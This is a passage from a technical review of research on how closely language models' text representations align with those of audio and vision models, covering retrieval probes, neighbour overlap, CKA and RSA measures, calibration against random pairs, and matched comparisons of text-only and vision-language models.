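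Labels therefore raised the score by about 3 points in the one comparison that isolates their effect. PaSST's further lead of 9 points could come from its training on FSD50K, its start as an image classifier or its design. PANN averaged only 4.6% even though it also trained on AudioSet's labels. Ngo and Kim suggest that it may do badly because it processes raw sound waves instead of spectrograms, or because it is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformers used in the other audio models.

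A high score with PaSST partly reflects the categories people chose for its training labels. AudioMAE's lower scores are better evidence that sounds themselves share structure with text. Li and colleagues likewise regarded the label-free MAE family, their lowest-ranked vision models, as their best evidence. GPT-2 XL scores 10% with AudioMAE, nearly five times chance.

Even AudioMAE is not fully independent of language, because AudioSet contains speech. A network trained on clips of people talking could learn some of the word associations that a text model learns. Ngo and Kim acknowledge this and propose testing audio models trained without human speech.

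The lack of labels may not be the main reason for AudioMAE's low scores. In *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026) trained vision networks from scratch on MS-COCO photographs. Some learned from labels, while another learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same photograph, such as different crops. That network had the highest neighbour overlap with both text models. If the same holds for sound, AudioMAE may score poorly because reconstructing a spectrogram requires it to encode details that no class name mentions.

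The ranking of audio models also depends on how researchers connect them to text. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) cites a comparison in which the audio model Dasheng outperformed models derived from Whisper, a speech recogniser, at retrieving sounds through a shallow mapping. When the audio models fed into a frozen language model instead, the Whisper-derived model led by 16 points in recall at 10. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the two models differed in size and the Whisper-derived one had already been trained with the rest of the system. It still shows that an audio model can be informative even if it scores low with a small mapping.

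### A ceiling set by the target model

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, prove that a frozen target model limits how well any text model can align with it. The basic reason is that text can predict only part of the target vector. For a target vector $s$, a text $t$ and any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s - f(t)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|s - \mathbb{E}[s \mid t]\big\|^2 .$$

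In the sound probe, the text is only a class name, so the best possible prediction is the average vector of that class's recordings. Even with a better language model or more training pairs, the probe cannot predict how one dog's bark differs from another's. The more an audio model's vectors reflect such differences, or background noise, the lower the best possible score.

They also prove that almost any text vectors reach this ceiling when there are fewer possible texts than dimensions. Even random vectors for the 144 class names would reach it, so, as with images, only held-out classes can show what a text model has learned.

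Balestriero and LeCun applied linear maps in 14 domains, including everyday sounds, recordings of brain activity during sleep, and physical simulations. The target models had been trained without text. In one test, they fitted a map from simulations to text on ten pairs. The map retrieved five descriptions for each new simulation, and a language model used them to answer questions about it. The answers scored 66.2, compared with 51.3 for the best vision-language model fine-tuned on the same ten pairs. With five random descriptions, the score fell to 36.4, so the retrieved descriptions contained relevant information.

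This is weaker evidence about ordinary text-only models, because Balestriero and LeCun trained their own text model for each domain. They had a language model rewrite the training texts in several ways and used a few hundred pairs to choose the version that gave the best retrieval. For everyday sounds, photographs, chest X-rays and proteins, training on the chosen version gave scores 44% to 65% higher than training on pieces of the original texts.

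### Sound or identity?

A mapping can place "bass drum" near "snare drum" because the text vectors encode that both are drums, even if they encode nothing about how drums sound. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) tests this kind of explanation more directly, using smell. It learns a map from the chemical composition of natural odours to a language model's vectors. The researchers prompted the model to describe the smell, taste, look, texture or colour of each source. On held-out mixtures, composition matched the smell and taste vectors best. But vectors for the source's name alone matched about as well, so the result could come from the vectors encoding what the source is.

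Tests that ask questions can separate the two more easily. *Imagine to Hear* (2025) includes tasks on recognising animal sounds and comparing pitch, and argues that the alignment Ngo and Kim found is not enough for language models to use auditory information effectively. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only tests of auditory knowledge help predict how well a language model will perform once it is connected to an audio model.

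Ngo and Kim used "the sound of" in every prompt, so their scores do not show whether the word "sound" made any difference. It might have, since *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that asking a text-only model to "hear" brings its representations closer to those of audio models. A retrieval probe could test this by changing the prompt to "the look of". If that retrieved recordings equally well, the probe would probably be matching the object's identity rather than its sound.

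## How fine the match between text and images is, 2024 to 2026

A mapping can often retrieve the right picture or recording just from the kind of thing a text describes, so a good score doesn't show how much finer detail the two models' representations share. Much of the recent research on this question compares frozen models directly, without a learned mapping, by measuring neighbour overlap, the share of nearest neighbours that paired items have in common.

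### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners know real objects only from their shadows.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence is the neighbour overlap at k = 10 between vision models' vectors for 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models' vectors for the captions. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text more accurately had a higher overlap with vision models. The highest score for any pair of models was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether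 the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

They also give a theoretical reason for convergence. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair of nearby events consists of $a$ and $b$. Under certain conditions, a contrastive model that learns to tell nearby pairs from random ones ends up with

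$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If waves make up 10% of events, gulls 5%, and the two together 2% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 0.02/(0.10 × 0.05) = 4. The frequencies are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same dot products, apart from the constant.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), also by Balestriero and LeCun, proves a related result for models that learn by predicting the representation of one view from another. If the training pairs for images and for text relate the same states of the world, the two models learn the same representation up to a rotation, so an orthogonal map could connect them exactly. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that language models match vision only partly because they learn by predicting the next word,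 and consecutive words are not two independent views of one scene.

The assumption that every event has one picture and one description is unrealistic. For example, Huh and colleagues note that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to express as an image. They expect the information that text and images share to limit the match. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed captions, and found that more detailed captions gave a higher overlap.

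Unlike a retrieval probe, neighbour overlap involves no mapping that could memorize its training pairs, so it needs no held-out categories. However, it can miss information that is prominent in one space and faint in the other, which a mapping could amplify. In the earlier example with a lemon, a tomato and two balls, retrieval was perfect although the overlap was zero. Both methods need pairs, and their results depend on the other items in the gallery, how many captions fit each picture, and what the captions mention.

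### Larger galleries

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched much larger galleries. They mainly used the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. When the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

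One of their examples shows why. The query is a photograph of a car, and the gallery contains only one other car. Both models will probably rank that car as the nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. Two more cars are then added, one of a different make in the same pose as the query and one of the same make in another pose. The vision model's nearest neighbour may now be the first of these, and the language model's may be the caption of the second, because it names the same make. The overlap at k = 1 would then fall to 0, although neither model has changed. At k = 2, both lists could contain the two new cars, and the overlap would still be 1.

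As the gallery grew to a million items, overlap between text and images at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold, while overlap between two models of the same modality at most halved. At k = 1, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model, which come from different families, also remained fairly stable.

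The overlap in neighbours between the text and image models falls from 0.135 in the small gallery to 0.008 in the largest, but it rises relative to chance, from about 14 times to about 12,000 times. Beating chance by a wide margin only shows that the two models share something. Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would have identical neighbours in a gallery of any size.

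Overlap between text and images stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was set to 1% of the gallery's size. In a gallery of a million, this means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbours, which can overlap substantially if both contain mostly cars. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. With a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000.

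Koepke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the fall in scores as the gallery grew. Scores still fell when they chose the best layers again for each gallery size and when they used other models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words from Google's Gemini raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. They found the same pattern when they compared text with video and with sound, using galleries of up to 100,000 items.

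Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale. In a larger gallery, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so smaller disagreements between two models are enough to change which items make the list. The results from Koepke and colleagues fit this explanation, and they also describe a fixed k (the number of neighbours compared) as a finer test in a larger gallery. But models of the same modality underwent the same change of scale and kept most of their overlap, so the near-total loss between text and images reflects a real difference in how the models arrange similar items.

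### One caption, many pictures

Koepke and colleagues also tested what happens when an item has several matches. They used one dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images for each prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions for each photograph.

This fall is mostly due to the way the match is measured. Suppose a prompt describes a dog on a beach and has 12 pictures. The nearest neighbours of one picture will mostly be the other 11, but the prompt occurs only once in the text gallery, so its neighbours must be other prompts. The two sets of neighbours will differ even if both models represent the scene equally well.

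Koepke and colleagues checked this with two measures that compare all the items at once. The first, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is the rank correlation between the distances for all pairs of items in one space and the distances for the same pairs in the other. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and an airplane, the similarities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 for images and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 for words. The three pairs have the same order in both spaces, so RSA is 1 even though the values differ.

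The second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), does depend on the values. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of the two models, with one row per item and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. These directions usually correspond to broad distinctions, such as between animals and buildings.

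As the number of images per prompt grew, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. The models' overall arrangements of the items were therefore about as similar as before, and only their lists of nearest neighbours changed.

Instance recall in a retrieval probe has the same fault, because it counts only one picture as correct even when others fit the caption equally well. If 12 pictures fit equally well, even an ideal mapping will retrieve the one counted as correct only about 8% of the time. In the Wikipedia data, 24.6% of images had more than one caption and 7.1% of captions went with more than one image.

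### Coarse and fine structure

A score below 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two good models of the same modality agree. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling in tests on ImageNet photographs with Gemini captions. The table gives text-image agreement as a percentage of that ceiling.

| Measure | What it compares | Percentage of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
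| CKA | Mostly the broadest differences | 83–92 |
| RSA over all photographs | The order of all distances | 51–58 |
| RSA within each category | The order of distances among, for example, photographs of one breed of dog | 77–85 |

Longer captions improved the match between text and image representations only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still below the ceiling. Different language models' representations, by contrast, matched one another closely at every caption length. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

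Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision models agree on broad categories and arrange the details differently. The first two rows of the table support this, but the third fits less well. If the models disagreed most about similar items, agreement within categories should be the furthest below its ceiling. Instead, it is much closer to its ceiling than agreement over all photographs is, and about as close as agreement between category averages. For those averages, RSA was 0.79 for text and images and 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, so text and images reached 84% of the ceiling.

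Another test supports their conclusion more directly. They reduced each model's vectors to the few directions with the most variation, then added the other directions back. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.75 with three directions to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, the same procedure lowered RSA by at most 0.02. The extra directions were not just noise, because adding them kept bringing each model's distances closer to those from its full vectors. When they replaced the individual photographs with category averages, RSA fell by only 0.05 to 0.08 across 12 language models. Much of the disagreement between vision and language models therefore concerns differences between individual photographs.

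### Calibration against random pairs

Similarity scores can also be high by chance, especially for large models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, one of which is the number of coordinates in each vector. Even for unrelated random vectors, CKA grows with the ratio of coordinates to items, and the largest vectors in the original comparison had eight times as many coordinates as there were items. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the number of coordinates.

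The other cause is the search for the best pair of layers. Comparing each layer of a 24-layer model with each layer of a 32-layer model takes 768 comparisons, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole calculation, including the search over layers. After many shuffles (200 in their synthetic tests), they take the score $\tau$ that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. For measures with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

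$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

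Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. They think the surviving neighbour overlap and the lost global similarity both measure the same coarse structure. Their larger galleries support this, since the overlap nearly vanished when k was a much smaller share of the gallery. Gröger and colleagues' correction removes the agreement that random pairing would produce, but it cannot show whether the remaining agreement is coarse or fine.

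Shi and colleagues question whether the loss of global similarity is real. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers whose vectors vary in the most directions, and these need not be the layers that match best. The correction can therefore subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score. Suppose a small and a large language model have maximum CKA scores of 0.50 and 0.55, with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.31, so the larger model now scores lower. In the first LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

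Their broader theory orders the tests by strictness. Two models that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances and on every list of neighbours, but the reverse is not true. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 have the same order as distances of 1, 4 and 9, so a test based on neighbours would find no difference, while CKA could. Huh and colleagues' theory predicts agreement on all distances, but their main evidence comes from comparing neighbour lists, a much less strict test.

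The theory also helps to interpret a newer measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and the kind of structure compared. Using minimum spanning trees, it found convergence at the global scale too, as Shi and colleagues report. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with links of the smallest total length, and it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1.

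### Do stronger language models still match better?

Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer language models follow the original trend, in which overlap with the vision model DINOv2 rises with language ability. They fitted a line to the 19 older models and used it to predict the overlap for 36 newer ones. The line had some predictive value when they measured ability by next-word prediction or common sense. When they used four tests of knowledge and reasoning instead, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average overlap did. The old line no longer fits, but overlap could still rise with ability, only more slowly.

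A later study, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found evidence of this by comparing 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. It measured ability by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between ability and overlap was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people. Calibration against random pairs did not change the DOCCI result. Caption length was not the main reason for the higher correlation on DOCCI, since it was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to about a tenth of their length.

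Caption quality therefore affects whether the trend is visible. But the correlation is based on only 21 models, and it is less certain than it would be with unrelated models because several are from the same families. Because the study used ten neighbours out of 1,024, it does not show that stronger language models match vision in finer detail.

The same researchers found the strongest match in the models' later layers, but never in the last one. On the Wikipedia data, the best match was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Ilharco and colleagues used only the last layer in their 2021 probe, so they may have missed some of the shared structure.

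About 100 dimensions preserved most of the match, compared with 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models' full vectors, but much stronger compression eliminated it. In the ImageNet test, just three directions gave the highest RSA. These results don't necessarily conflict, because three directions may be enough to order most distances roughly but not to determine which ten of 1,024 items are nearest.

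On DOCCI and MS-COCO, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had a neighbour overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. The overlap between CLIP's image and text vectors was lower than that of the best pairs, even though CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor substitute for a retrieval score.

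### Noise in the captions

Two people who describe the same photograph will mention different things. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats the vector of a caption as the sum of a part that all captions of the scene share and a part specific to that caption. The second part lowers the measured similarity to images. Under this model, with the same split for images,

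$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ compares the shared parts and each $A$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. For the average of $r$ captions,

$$A_{\text{text}} = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W/r\|_F}.$$

Here $B$ is the covariance between scenes, and $W$ is the average covariance among captions of the same scene. As $r$ grows, $W/r$ shrinks and the reliability approaches 1.

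Kutlu estimated these quantities for 16 language models and a large version of DINOv2, using 3,200 MS-COCO photographs with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. The reliability of a single caption ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 for the photographs and from 0.20 to 0.58 for the clips.

These differences can change which language model appears to match vision best. On the video clips, the shared part had a CKA of 0.516 for MiniLM, a 22-million-parameter model designed to represent whole sentences, and 0.546 for Pythia, a text-only model with 6.9 billion parameters. But the reliability of a single caption was 0.577 for MiniLM and 0.350 for Pythia. Leaving out the small loss on the video side, the single-caption scores are 0.516 × 0.577 = 0.30 for MiniLM and 0.546 × 0.350 = 0.19 for Pythia. MiniLM appears far better because it gives similar vectors to different captions of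 the same clip, although its shared part matches the videos slightly less well.

The correction worked well on the video clips. Kutlu used only two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. On photographs, the errors were about 0.01, but the test failed the standard set in advance because the uncertainty was too large.

After correction, the similarity between text and image representations on the photographs was quite close to the same-modality ceiling. DINOv2's CKA with the best-matching vision model from another family was only 0.058 higher than its average CKA with three language models of about 7 billion parameters. However, Kutlu used only CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, so the small gap does not show that the representations match in detail. The correction also cannot recover anything that people never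 mention in captions.

The wording of captions also affects the ceiling. Two language models look more alike when they read the same caption, because they share its wording, so Kutlu gives them different captions of the same scene. Koepke and colleagues used identical captions, so their ceiling for language models may be too high.

Averaging captions also helps a learned mapping. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) fitted ridge regressions between text and image vectors for 1,000 MS-COCO photographs. The correlation between predicted and actual coordinates on held-out items rose as they averaged more captions per photograph, though the gains stopped at about ten captions when they mapped images to text. Averaging did not help when they shuffled the pairs, so the gain depended on the captions describing the right photograph.

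He and colleagues also used pairs of generated images for which people had chosen the better match to a prompt. The preferred images had higher scores in both directions. The researchers interpret this as agreement on fine detail, but the rejected images may have lacked an object that the prompt named, in which case broad information would be enough to explain the result.

### Consequences for retrieval probes

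Tests with the same number of candidates can be very easy or very hard. Suppose a mapping always finds the right category but chooses at random within it. Its recall at 1 is 100% in a gallery of 1,000 photographs, each from a different category, but only 2% if the gallery has 50 photographs from each of 20 categories. Testing for finer detail therefore requires many candidates from the correct category, as in the 2021 test by Jiao and colleagues, where all 100 candidates showed the same kind of object.

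Researchers should also report results for several gallery sizes. As the gallery grows, recall at a fixed k falls for any imperfect mapping, as it did in the 2021 comparison with people. How quickly it falls shows how precisely the mapping places the correct item. Raising k in proportion to the gallery is less informative because it keeps recall roughly constant for any mapping, provided the extra candidates come from the same source.

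Some drop in retrieval accuracy is inevitable as the gallery grows, so the researcher needs a ceiling for comparison. One way to get it is to replace the language model with a second vision model and fit the same kind of mapping to the target model with the same training pairs. If retrieval from the second vision model also drops sharply in a large gallery, the cause may be the mapping or the target model. If only retrieval from text drops sharply, the text vectors probably lack the necessary detail, or it was missing from the captions.

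Several captions per picture help to separate those last two explanations, because researchers can compare retrieval from single captions with retrieval from their average, using the same pictures and gallery. If averaging improves retrieval a lot, the wording of individual captions had hidden some of the match. Researchers should also count every picture that fits the caption as correct, or remove the extra ones from the gallery. Otherwise, a mapping can lose points for retrieving a suitable picture.

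A control with shuffled pairs has to repeat every choice made in the real test, including the search for the best layer. A researcher who picks the layer using the real pairs and then runs the control only on that layer will underestimate how much of the score came from the search.

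## Whether training on images adds visual structure to text representations, 2021 to 2026

Developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting a vision model to a finished language model and training the combination, often to answer questions about images. This training normally changes the language model's weights, so it could change how the model represents text without an image. If it makes the text vectors more visual, a retrieval probe should score higher on the language model after the training than before.

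A fair comparison needs two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on images. ViLBERT-MT had a small lead over BERT in the 2021 probe, but the comparison was not fair in this sense because ViLBERT-MT had also trained on captions from the probe's own dataset.

### The same text with and without images

Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021), in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, paired each of two BERT-type models with a text-only version of the same design. They trained VideoBERT on about 300,000 cooking videos and the speech in them, and VisualBERT on MS-COCO photographs and captions. They trained the text-only versions on the same transcripts or captions.

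One of their tests was PIQA, in which a model chooses the better of two ways to reach a physical goal, such as taking the gloss off furniture with steel wool or with a cotton ball. The table gives the percent accuracy of three kinds of classifier, compared with 50% for chance.

| Model | Linear | Small network | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| VideoBERT, text only | 57.9 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
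| VideoBERT, with video | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.7 |
| VisualBERT, text only | 54.8 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| VisualBERT, with images | 55.8 | 59.1 | 61.7 |

Training on images raised scores in five of the six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. With the linear classifier, training on cooking transcripts instead of BERT's usual text added 2.4 points, while adding the video contributed only 0.6. A vision-language model can therefore beat an ordinary text model partly because of its training text. On tests of sentence structure, such as identifying which object an action affects, the differences were about half a point.

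Yun and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the adjective modifying a noun, as in "sharp knife", from the noun's vector. Accuracy was 98.2% for VisualBERT, 98.4% for its text-only version and 96.8% for ordinary BERT. Training on images made no difference between the first two. BERT's high accuracy is direct evidence that its noun vectors contain information about adjectives, which could help explain why adjectives in the caption improved retrieval in the 2021 probe.

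### Colours and shapes in CLIP's text model

Two years later, *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) found much larger differences. It tested the text models from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and FLAVA, all trained with images, on the typical colours and shapes of things, using only text.

BERT can fill in a blank, as in "a picture of a [blank] banana", but CLIP's text model only produces vectors. Alper and colleagues therefore devised Stroop probing, named after the finding that people respond more slowly to a colour word printed in a different colour. It computes a vector $v_m$ for the sentence with a placeholder and a vector $v_c$ for the sentence with each candidate word $c$, then chooses

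$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \cos(v_m, v_c).$$

The idea is that a fitting word disturbs the sentence's vector less than a surprising one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Choices | Best text-only model | CLIP | OpenCLIP | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of 52 things | 9 | 49.0 | 84.3 | 94.1 | 88.2 |
| Colours of 15 fruits and vegetables | 9 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Shapes of 109 things | 3 | 58.7 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
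| Missing verbs in children's books | 10 | 91.4 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 11.6 |

The models trained with images had no general advantage, since they scored close to chance at choosing verbs (last row). Their lead on colours does not seem to come from Stroop probing either, because a text-only sentence model tested the same way scored only 19.8% on the 52 things.

However, these are not matched pairs, since CLIP and BERT were trained on different text and tasks. Alper and colleagues examined the captions used to train OpenCLIP and concluded that the way captions mention typical colours could not be the main explanation for the difference. The training task may matter more. CLIP's text model learned only by matching captions to images, which rewards knowing that bananas are yellow and makes little use of grammar. VisualBERT, by contrast, mainly continued to predict words.

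### Shapes described in code

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, returned to matched pairs, using much larger models. They compared Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) with Qwen 2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo (12 billion) with Pixtral. The second model in each pair is a vision-language model built from the first.

Their texts were short Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one edge at a time. Each shape takes four commands, such as `draw.line([79.01, 1.54, 77.98, 53.53])`, and the commands for all the shapes are in random order. Running the program produces the picture, so the code and the picture specify exactly the same shapes. The shapes are obvious in the picture, but a model reading the code has to work out which four edges join up and whether their angles are right angles.

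The models had to count the rectangles and the trapeziums, and an answer was correct only if both numbers were right. The vision-language models did well with pictures. When given only the code, they scored far lower, about the same as the text-only versions, with or without worked examples and written reasoning. Singh and colleagues also tried LLaVA, an older vision-language model, but it got only 6% of the pictures right, so it had little visual skill to transfer.

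The models were much better at counting all the shapes, because they could follow the coordinates around each closed loop. They had difficulty telling a rectangle from a trapezium, since both have four corners.

### The probe on both versions

The retrieval probe tested whether the vision-language models nevertheless represented the code more visually. Singh and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each program at six evenly spaced layers. One matrix mapped these text vectors, and another mapped image vectors from DINOv2, into a shared space of 1,536 dimensions, where the probe compared them by cosine similarity. Singh and colleagues trained both matrices with InfoNCE on 9,600 scenes. The score was how often the true partner ranked first in a batch of 256 pairs, averaged over text-to-image and image-to-text search, so chance was 0.4%.

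For both families, the scores peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. In the middle layers, both versions of each model scored well above chance and above a control language model with random weights. The vision-language models' scores closely followed those of the text-only versions and were usually no higher. Linear classifiers that predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the same vectors gave a similar result.

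Singh and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with MS-COCO photographs and captions, and again the two versions scored about the same. They also replaced DINOv2 with SigLIP, an image model trained with text. This raised all the scores, but the two versions still scored about the same.

The settings of the loss may have kept the scores down. Singh and colleagues divided each cosine by a fixed temperature of 0.5. Even if the true pair has a cosine of 1 and the other 255 have a cosine of 0, InfoNCE gives the true pair a probability of only

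$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 255} \approx 2.8\%.$$

A distractor with a cosine of 0.9 counts only about six times as much as one with a cosine of 0, so training puts little emphasis on the pictures that are easiest to confuse. This is equally true of both versions, so it affects the size of the scores more than the comparison between the versions.

A learned linear map could also miss a change if training on images only made visual information more prominent, because the matrix fitted to the text-only version could amplify that information to compensate. Equal scores therefore show that about the same information is available to a linear map in both versions, but the geometry of their vectors may still differ. Neighbour overlap or CKA could detect a change in prominence.

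### What else could match code to pictures

A probe can find the right picture without identifying any shapes, because the number of commands gives the total number of shapes. Under the study's procedure for generating scenes, this total ranges from one to eight with equal probability. A probe that used only the total and picked at random among the pictures that share it would find one match per total on average, or 8 in a batch of 256 (3.1%, about eight times chance). A probe that used the separate counts of rectangles and trapeziums would score about 14.5%, because a typical batch contains about 37 different combinations of those counts.

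The size of the canvas, which is in the first line of each program and varies with the scene, could help much more. In the published examples, single shapes have canvases of 69 × 65 and 75 × 85 pixels, and one pair of shapes has a canvas of 147 × 257. Few scenes in a batch would have exactly the same size, so a probe could in principle find nearly every picture by matching canvas sizes. How well this works depends on whether DINOv2's vectors reflect the canvas, for example through how large the shapes look after rescaling. Tilt is another cue, because upright shapes tend to have round coordinates such as 88.00, while tilted ones have irregular decimals.

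The control with random weights rules out some of these shortcuts. A random language model still gives different tokens different vectors, so their average reflects which tokens occur and how often. The control's low score shows that a linear map cannot retrieve many pictures from that information alone. But a trained model may represent numbers, including the width and height of a canvas, better than a random one. The trained model's higher score therefore shows that training on text made something about the scenes easier to extract, though not necessarily their shapes.

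Both versions receive the same code, so shortcuts do not explain why their scores are so close. Shortcuts could still hide a real difference if they account for most of the successful matches. The MS-COCO test is useful here because captions contain no canvas sizes or coordinates. A stricter test with code would use a gallery of scenes with the same canvas and number of shapes, some differing only in having a trapezium instead of a rectangle.

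### Training text vectors to match image vectors

The two versions could also have tied because the model had already learned all the visual structure it could from text, leaving nothing for images to add. Singh and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, in which one copy of a model learns to imitate another.

They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL. The teacher copy received a picture and the student copy received only the code for it. Both inputs ended with the marker that opens the model's reply. At that position, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's vector in each of the $L$ layers:

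$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \frac{h_S^{(\ell)}}{\|h_S^{(\ell)}\|} - \frac{h_T^{(\ell)}}{\|h_T^{(\ell)}\|} \right\|^2,$$

where $h_S^{(\ell)}$ and $h_T^{(\ell)}$ are the student's and teacher's vectors of $d$ numbers. The training included no instruction to count and no correct counts.

The student then usually counted shapes from code more accurately than either the original vision-language model or the text-only version. It had trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but the improvement extended to scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 72.5% to 70.1%.

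The student had the same design as the original model and received the same code, so neither the architecture nor the text had limited the original model. Improvement was possible, but ordinary training on questions about images had not produced it. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the pictures, because the student also practised on thousands of programs and the study has no control in which a student imitates the vectors of the wrong pictures. The student's retrieval scores against DINOv2 also rose, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that practice with this kind of code could have contributed.

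Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, used a related method on general text. They trained language models to predict words while rewarding similarity between the models' vectors for captions and a frozen vision model's vectors for the matching images. This raised the average accuracy of a small GPT-2 trained from scratch by 1.2 points on six language tests when they measured similarity by CKA. When they fine-tuned larger models, some of the biggest gains, up to 2.65 points, were on school mathematics, so the benefit may come from something other than knowledge of how things look.

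### Better use of the same knowledge

Training on images sometimes improves performance on text without adding knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with their vision-language versions. The models read descriptions of scenes and answered questions such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. The vision-language version did better in six of the seven pairs, and the exception was an early LLaVA model.

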